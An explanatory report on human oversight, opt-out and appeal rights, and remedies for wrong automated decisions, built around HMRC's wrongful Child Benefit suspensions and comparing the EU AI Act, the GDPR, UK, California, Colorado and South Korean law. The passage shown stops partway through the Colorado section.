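# Human Oversight, Opt-Out Rights and the Repair of Harm from AI Decisions

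## How does a wrong AI decision come to be noticed and put right?

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a state benefit or medical cover. Some of these systems learn from data, while many others apply fixed rules or match one database against another. All of them make mistakes, and organisations rely on people to deal with them. Human oversight means that a person watches a system in use and corrects, overrides or stops it when needed. An opt-out is a person's choice, before a decision is made, to have it made without the system. A remedy puts the harm right by correcting the decision, compensating the person or repairing the system for everyone affected. Responsibility for oversight, opt-outs and remedies is shared between the developer, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make or support decisions about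 people.

### A benefit stopped over a trip nobody took

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote to Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, claiming that she had moved to Spain. Pearson has no passport and has never been there. She told The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, that she took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive (*'Deeply troubling'*). She then contacted HMRC, which reinstated the benefit a week later.

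The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reconstructed the wider episode in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC sent Child Benefit records to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for twelve weeks or more. The airline data show who meant to travel, so a cancelled holiday can look like a departure. A family that flew out and came home by ferry can also look as if it never returned.

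HMRC knew about these gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any. In May 2025 a staff workshop moved that check to the end of the process, mainly because temporary workers would handle the cases and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for them. From August HMRC stopped each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, and by the end of October it had suspended 23,794 claims.

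A rise in phone calls revealed the problem. HMRC was counting ineligible claimants and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of how eligible parents were affected. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but calls about this exercise rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, and journalists and members of Parliament were hearing the same stories. Around mid-October, HMRC accepted that it had to act. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which led to 5,327 payments being automatically reinstated by mid-November, and let other parents confirm their eligibility by phone.

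By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the 23,800 claimants as eligible and backdated their money, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament (Marks, 2026). This figure may overstate or understate the number of wrong suspensions. The National Audit Office thinks the phone route probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible people may have passed. HMRC also ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so the 9,300 it classed as ineligible would include any eligible parent who never answered the letter, which Pearson also ignored at first.

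Sources disagree on whether this was an AI decision. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the matching system as "AI-driven" in a machine-written summary. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff suspended the payments. The disagreement matters legally because many protections apply only to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person understands the output, weighs other evidence and has authority to change the result. Under either description, the case helps show how an error gets repaired, because a computer match wrongly identified people, staff acted on it, and the parents had to sort it out.

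### Where a person can step in

A person can act before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or after a complaint. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that supervising the system while it runs may be the most consequential, because an operator can still step in before the output does any harm.

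The payroll check in HMRC's pilot was a safeguard of this sort, and the National Audit Office's figures allow a rough estimate of how well it worked. The check removed 527 matches but missed another 1,411 claimants, who lost their payments for a time and later turned out to be eligible. It therefore caught about 27% of the known false matches before payments stopped. The true share was probably a little lower, since the figures leave out eligible people who never replied.

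Monitoring a system while it runs is a different job from reviewing individual cases, and often a different person does it. Nobody reading one claimant's file could have seen that calls had risen from 4% of open enquiries to 13% within a month. Someone had to look at the totals and have the power to stop new cases. HMRC stopped them at the end of October.

After a complaint, the person affected has to take the next step. Opting out is no longer possible, because it happens before the decision. The parents whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended never had that chance, since the suspension and the first letter came together. Contesting a decision means challenging it once it has been made. An appeal is the formal way to do this, but a Child Benefit claimant must first ask HMRC for a Mandatory Reconsideration. A challenge should lead to human review, in which a person looks at the decision afresh,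 and a right to contest is of little use without it. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, Sharna Vincent, whose family had cancelled a trip to Portugal because of serious illness, described her call to the helpline. She explained that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, and "they weren't interested", although this was just the kind of evidence the abandoned payroll check had looked for.

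Backdating a benefit gives people the money they were owed, but it does not compensate them for the weeks they went without it or the hours they spent collecting bank statements and medical records. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC interprets the low total as a sign that few people had cause to complain, but it could equally mean that few people asked.

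### One corrected case and all the others

HMRC restored Pearson's benefit, but the matching rule that had picked her out went on working as before. Automated errors differ from a clerk's occasional slips mainly because the same fault gives the same wrong answer every time the system processes the same kind of record. An official can correct a single file without asking why it was wrong, and may have no way of reporting the error to the people who run the system.

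HMRC was restoring parents' payments one at a time while the same process was still stopping other parents' payments by the thousand. In the week of 20 October, after HMRC had recognised the problem and while its staff were taking 2,798 calls, it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight means halting or changing a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. The radiologist may correct every error for years without the model improving. Systemic oversight means looking across many outputs and then retraining or redesigning the system, or changing the work around it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties.

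HMRC eventually repaired the system. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records before opening an enquiry, used ferry and rail data as well as flight data, left out Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland, and given people a month to answer before it stops any money. Marks reports that claimants were ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process, compared with 39% in the first rollout, so more than half of these enquiries still reached people who were entitled to the benefit. The bigger improvement is that parents who answer in time now keep receiving the payment during the enquiry.

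A system-wide repair also has limits. The payroll check cannot help anyone outside the payroll system, such as Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer whose work trip to Mexico had been postponed. She told The Detail that she had to send in her bank and medical records. The check also does not correct the source data. Pearson got her money back but was still trying to learn from the Home Office how a journey to Spain had been recorded under her name. A later change can also undo a repair. One cause of the 2025 errors was that the search period had grown from twelve months to five years without HMRC noticing, which raised the risk of flagging parents whose children were born after the supposed absence. HMRC and the Home Office are now discussing a longer period again, with a safeguard against that mistake.

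### The chain as a formula

Leaving system-wide repair aside for a moment, a wrong decision about one person gets corrected in one of two ways. An overseer catches it, or the person contests it and wins. The second route has several steps, and a failure at any of them ends it. This gives a simple formula:

**share of errors repaired = h + (1 − h) × k × c × r**

Here *h* is the chance that an overseer catches the error, so (1 − *h*) is the share of errors that get past the overseer. Of the people affected by those errors, *k* is the proportion who know that a system was involved, and *c* is the proportion of those who contest the decision. Finally, *r* is the proportion of contested errors that review corrects.

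In an invented example with 1,000 wrong decisions, *h* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.7. The overseer catches 200 errors. Of the other 800 people, 400 know about the system, 40 of them contest, and review corrects 28 decisions. In total, 228 errors are corrected and 772 stand. Without an overseer, 500 people know about the system, 50 contest and 35 get a correction. The table adds some variations, also with invented figures.

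| Invented case, per 1,000 wrong decisions | h | k | c | r | Caught by overseer | Repaired after contest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| No overseer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Review never fails | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Everyone knows about the system | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 200 | 56 | 256 |
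| Token overseer, few people told | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20 | 7 | 27 |

The share of the remaining errors that appeals repair is the product of *k*, *c* and *r*, so it cannot exceed the smallest of the three. If one person in ten contests, even flawless review leaves at least nine in ten of those errors in place. An appeal process can therefore have a high success rate and still repair very few errors.

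In the last row of the table, having an overseer does worse than having none. This can happen because *h* and *k* are not independent in practice. The overseer may catch almost nothing, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The overseer's presence may also give the deployer a reason not to disclose the system. Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that a deployer can read EU data law narrowly, treat a decision involving a human as not automated, and so not tell people about the system. People who don't know about the system can hardly use rights that depend on knowing about it.

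The formula does not account for time or partial remedies. A benefit restored in a week and one restored in three months both count as repaired, and HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. The EDPS mentions suspects whom a system picks out and whom police release after a human assessment. Counting such a case as a success ignores the arrest. Some people also contest a decision without knowing that a system was involved, because their money has stopped. That is easier for a parent with an empty bank account than for a job applicant who hears nothing, so *k* matters more in some settings than in others. Because the formula covers only wrong decisions, it also misses correct ones that an overseer wrongly overturns, a risk that Gaube and colleagues raise.

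The largest omission is system-wide correction. The returned payroll check reached 5,327 claimants at once, whether or not they had contested anything. A few appeals can also lead to system-wide correction if someone treats them as evidence about the system, so one complaint may help correct many more decisions than the one it was about.

### Where the idea comes from

The legal idea behind these safeguards is older than modern AI. France adopted its law on computing, files and liberties on 6 January 1978 (CNIL, 2023). Article 2, in the text that the Sénat adopted, barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile. In an earlier reading by the Sénat, the rule for administrative and private decisions was looser and said only that automated processing could not be the *sole* basis. The EU's 1995 data protection directive took up the looser version, giving people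 a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps that wording in Article 22. An organisation that adds a person to the process can therefore argue that the rule no longer applies, in which case the protection depends largely on what the law requires that person to do.

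## What do AI laws require of the people who oversee a system?

The GDPR does not define what the person in the process has to do. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. It treats an AI system much like a lift or a toy under EU law, as a product whose maker must deal with its risks before sale. It requires human oversight as one of the safety measures. Article 14 covers what the developer has to build, and Article 26 covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system.

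### Which systems, and from when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. *Artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives medical devices and machinery as examples of regulated products, and recruitment and critical infrastructure as examples of listed purposes. The list also includes education, credit scoring, public services and asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

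None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act seems to close a loophole in the GDPR, which lets organisations avoid some rules by adding a person to the process. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. An employer would therefore not avoid Article 14 by having a recruiter make the final choice.

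Systems can still avoid the high-risk rules in other ways. Article 6(3) lets a developer decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn such a "supporting" output into the real decision, and that no authority reviews the developer's decision before the system goes on sale. However, a listed system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Software that applies fixed rules may fall outside the Act altogether. Laux and Ruschemeier think the credit score produced by the German company SCHUFA probably does, and a data match like HMRC's could too.

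### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as amended to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

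Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". HMRC's Child Benefit exercise helps illustrate the list, although the Act doesn't cover HMRC because it is outside the EU.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this would have meant at HMRC |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that airline data include cancelled trips and miss ferry journeys; follow the call figures |
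| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a computer match can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read a match as "no return flight found" and not as "this family has emigrated" |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Close the case and keep paying |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Halt new enquiries |

The developer must supply a system that makes these things possible. Paragraph 4 does not require the overseer to catch a particular share of errors, and a person can have all five abilities without ever using them.

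Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the double check disproportionate. This exception matters because a false match in these fields can do great damage. Article 26 still bars police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event.

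### The people whom the deployer must assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Under this rule, a deployer would struggle to defend HMRC's reason for postponing its payroll check, because temporary workers who cannot carry out the main check are unlikely to be competent to oversee the match.

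The article is vaguer about working conditions. It sets no minimum staffing level or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether an official with full authority but only one minute per file has "the necessary support".

Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, even when it only assists a human decision. In the earlier formula, this duty raises *k*, the share of affected people who know about the system, however good the overseer is. For high-risk systems, it also removes the incentive for secrecy that Levitina describes.

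An overseer still depends on the information the developer provides. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on an example of a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The system extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and ranks them into a shortlist, from which recruiters choose. Its developer has to show that it satisfies the Act, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the company that made the model. The employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it. The shortlist also makes oversight harder, because a recruiter can take part in every hire without ever opening the application of someone the system ranked too low.

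### Being present and being effective

If a law requires only that a person take part in the process, a deployer can comply by assigning someone, and an inspector can confirm this from an organisation chart. If the law requires effective oversight, that person's work must reduce harm, and an inspector needs evidence about errors to check that it does.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what would happen without the person. In a constitutive role, the process cannot produce a decision until the person acts, as when a computer carries out its suggestion only after a human approves it. In a corrective role, decisions go out by default but the person can prevent or change them, as when a computer allows a short time for a veto and then goes ahead. An official who clicks "approve" on every file still has a constitutive role, however little thought they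 give each one.

Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to take part in each decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone who is ready and able to step in. They conclude that the second approach, done well, may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual and includes no data on errors caught, but some simple arithmetic helps to test it.

The chance *h* that a person catches an error is the share of wrong decisions the person looks at, multiplied by the share of those the person recognises as wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that hurried officials sign off every decision and recognise 5% of the errors. Then *h* = 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. An overseer who samples a tenth of the decisions in time to change them and recognises 60% of the errors has *h* = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is slightly better and requires reading only a tenth as many decisions.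 Officials who signed off every decision with the same care would reach 0.6. The claim therefore holds against rubber-stamping, the comparison Baum and Laux draw, but it fails on this measure if officials check every decision properly before signing it off.

The arithmetic leaves out an overseer's power to stop the whole system, and HMRC's experience supports Baum and Laux on this point. If HMRC's staff suspended the payments themselves, they were acting as gates, and the wrong suspensions still went through. The exercise ended only after people looked at the totals, which was too late for the parents already affected.

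A gate also fails more safely than a switch in many settings. If the official responsible is ill or overloaded, decisions wait at a gate but go out unchecked with a switch. Waiting can hurt someone who needs a first benefit payment, but it does no harm to a person whom a camera has wrongly identified. The two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate, since the deployer may not act without both confirmations. Article 14 is therefore less purely corrective than Baum and Laux's contrast suggests, and it uses a gate in one of the cases where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest.

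The AI Act and the GDPR can both apply to the same decision. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender's answer depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

### Who can do something about automation bias?

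Article 14 is, to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It obliges developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that this duty falls only on developers, when deployers also control some of the causes. Psychologists link the bias to the design of the screen and the way it presents information, but also to workload, task complexity, training, tiredness and whether people are accountable for the outcome. Although the developer designs the screen, the deployer decides how many files an official has to clear in a day, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention the bias.

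Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as one of notification. Developers can easily add a sentence to the manual, but reading it doesn't reduce an official's caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they say, developers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, and deployers should share the duty for everything they control. This is a plausible way to read the two articles together, although no court can test it until the rules apply.

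Proof would be difficult even on the stricter reading. A single wrong approval does not establish automation bias, because the official may have thought carefully and agreed with the machine. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of oversight and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

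People may also disagree about the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's own fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer who lets the shortlist stand may be deferring to the machine, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate is little evidence of unfairness.

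Concentrating on one bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A developer might satisfy the duty by having the system express doubt about its own outputs. Overseers might then overturn correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

### Standards and guidelines issued in 2026

Technical standards may settle some of these points. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the EU has formally recognised a harmonised standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took comments until 7 October.

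The draft standard has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Testing goes beyond the wording of Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubted that standards bodies would be keen to prescribe it. The draft also covers overload, the time an overseer has to react, and systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time. How much this helps with workload is uncertain, because the British standards body BSI says on its page about the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, that the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

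The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, cover which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements themselves, and the duties of developers and deployers, to later guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14.

### California and South Korea

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, said it would ensure that businesses "do not rely entirely on robo bosses to fire or discipline workers". The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct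 a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. On paper, this gives the reviewer a real veto. The rule does not cover hiring decisions.

Corroboration can be a weak test, however. The reviewer may use other material, such as personnel files and witness interviews, but may also use the same data that produced the output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, cites delivery vans whose AI cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who checked such a penalty against the camera system's own log would find the same fault recorded. The June version required an "independent investigation" and covered independent contractors, but the legislature later dropped both. It had already removed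 a right for workers to sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the remaining rules, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. If the employer did rely primarily on a system, the employee receives a written notice with the decision, saying so and stating that a human corroborated the output. The notice and the human check depend on the word "primarily", which the statute does not define, so employers have a reason to describe a score as one factor among several.

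South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to provide for human management and supervision of it. The article also requires risk management, explanations and user protection. The Act does not specify what the supervisor must know or be able to do. The science ministry can publish details of these duties and recommend that businesses follow them.

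| Law | Who must oversee | What that person must be able to do | Does anyone have to measure whether it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | Understand and interpret the system, stay aware of automation bias, override and stop | No set measure; the developer must show that the design complies, and the deployer monitors the system |
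| California, SB 947 | A human whom the employer directs | Corroborate the output, or block its use | No; enforcers can examine particular decisions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | A person, with no stated qualifications | Manage and supervise | No; businesses must keep records of their safety measures |

None of the three laws requires a deployer to count how often its overseers disagree with the system, or how often they are right when they do. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. These may help an inspector reconstruct what the system did, but calculating *h* also requires a count of the wrong outputs that the overseers let through.

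## When can a person refuse an automated decision or get a human one?

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act put duties on organisations, but they do not let a rejected job applicant demand that a person decide instead. That right usually comes from data protection or consumer law, and its form varies by jurisdiction. The EU forbids solely automated decisions, with exceptions. California lets people opt out, but a business can often avoid offering this. The UK and Colorado mostly let the decision go ahead and offer human review afterwards.

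### The GDPR's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

The EU's data protection authorities, in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), read the GDPR's "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as a prohibition rather than an opt-out. The Court of Justice took the same view in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. An organisation therefore needs a legal ground before it automates such a decision, even if no one objects.

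Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Consent is a weak ground in recruitment, because applicants who fear losing their chance at the job can hardly refuse freely.

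An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and in SCHUFA the Court interpreted those safeguards as including at least the same three rights. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, the conditions are stricter, and the organisation needs both safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

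Of these three exceptions, only the consent ground lets a person refuse an automated decision, by withholding consent. Under the other two, the organisation can automate the decision first and offer human review later, so most people whom Article 22 protects get human review rather than a right to refuse.

### Two rulings about credit scores

In the SCHUFA case, a woman who had been turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If that were right, Article 22 would not have protected her against either company. SCHUFA would only have calculated the score, and the lender could have said that an employee signed the refusal, even if that employee could not explain the score.

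The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of the three grounds and must be able to explain what it did. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, but the parties could still dispute how strongly an employer relied on a score, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

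In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

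Such an explanation helps the person judge whether to contest the decision and what to submit. But the rulings concern only solely automated decisions, or scores that amount to them. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a person took a real part in them. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law does not already provide for an explanation. It will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that define those high-risk systems start to apply.

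Article 86 does not require the deployer to reconsider the decision. An applicant who learns that the software misread her CV has a good argument, but if a recruiter was meaningfully involved, neither Article 86 nor Article 22 requires anyone to consider it.

### What the Digital Omnibus on data would change

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other data laws, as a companion to the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal is still under negotiation. The Commission's version would change Article 22 to state when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would keep the three grounds for such decisions and the right to human intervention.

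The change with the most practical effect concerns the contract ground. An organisation could rely on it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, an employer with 300 applications would struggle to show that it needs software to reject people, because a recruiter could read all 300 in a few days. Under the new wording, that would no longer count against the employer. The meaning of "necessary" would then be unclear. Every employment contract requires somebody to decide whom to hire, so on a broad reading the ground could cover nearly all automated hiring.

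The position on Article 22 has shifted in the Council, where the member states negotiate. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text from early in the year that appeared to drop the restructuring. By 22 June, the Council's presidency was proposing to amend the article again. That draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the language of a right, but its preamble keeps the Commission's point about contracts: an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The preamble adds that the organisation should use the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. This test is narrower than the one in the 2018 guidelines because it compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human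 decision.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament therefore had no common proposal on Article 22 at that point, only proposals from individual members. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.

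### The UK replaces the prohibition with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. This change goes further than what the Commission proposes.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B still restricts the use of sensitive data in significant automated decisions. An organisation may use such data only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis for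 using data that the 2025 Act created.

Other significant decisions no longer need one of the three special grounds, but Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer can therefore reject job applicants automatically without showing that automation is necessary, as long as the data are not sensitive and applicants can reach a human afterwards.

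Under Article 22D, ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case involve a meaningful human role. This could help people if ministers decide that cursory checks don't count. But ministers could also remove protection from a whole class of decisions by treating them as having a meaningful human role, since the safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions without one. In a case like HMRC's, whether the human role was meaningful would depend on what staff looked at before they suspended the payments.

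### California's opt-out

California comes closest to a true opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. They apply to for-profit businesses above certain revenue or data-use thresholds, not to public agencies.

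ADMT, in these regulations, is technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. It substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to decide without "human involvement", which has a three-part test. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
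- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any part is missing, the technology counts as ADMT even if a person signed off on the result. Earlier drafts also covered technology that only helped a human decide, but the agency dropped that wording in 2025.

Before a business uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, it must give people notice explaining why it is using the technology, how the technology works and what happens to those who opt out. It must then let people opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has up to 15 business days to stop.

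The regulations contain three exceptions to the opt-out.

Under the human appeal exception, which covers any significant decision, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, and must analyse it together with other relevant information and consider any information the person submits. The business must explain clearly how to appeal. A lender that maintains a proper appeal process can therefore refuse every request to keep the software out of a loan decision.

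The other two exceptions concern work and education. One applies to hiring and to admission to a course, if the business uses the ADMT solely to assess how well the person would perform. The other applies to assigning work and setting pay, if the business uses the ADMT solely for that purpose. In both cases the ADMT must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. Neither exception requires the business to offer an appeal, so an employer who qualifies for the hiring exception can deny applicants both the opt-out and human review.

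Replacing a right to opt out with a right to appeal does not necessarily leave people worse off. People have to opt out before they know whether the system will get their case wrong, but they can appeal after an error has hurt them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender's system wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants. If 20 people opt out at random, the system would have wrongly rejected only one of them on average, and the loan officer who takes over that case may also make a mistake. If 10% of the 50 appeal and reviewers correct 70% of those cases, three or four people get their loan.

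The comparison depends on the word "random", though. Someone with an unusual work history, or whose name the software has confused with another person's before, has good reason to expect a bad decision and gains far more by opting out. An appeal also comes only after the refusal, and the reviewer starts out already seeing the system's answer. A law could require both an opt-out and an appeal, but California lets the business choose which to offer.

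### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's law will apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, the same date as California's deadline. In May 2026 the legislature replaced its broader 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, with this law, SB 26-189. The bill passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to its official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

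The new law gives people no right to opt out. The deployer must notify them before using the system, which it can do through a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then have inaccurate personal data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

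The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the review in some detail. The deployer designates the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
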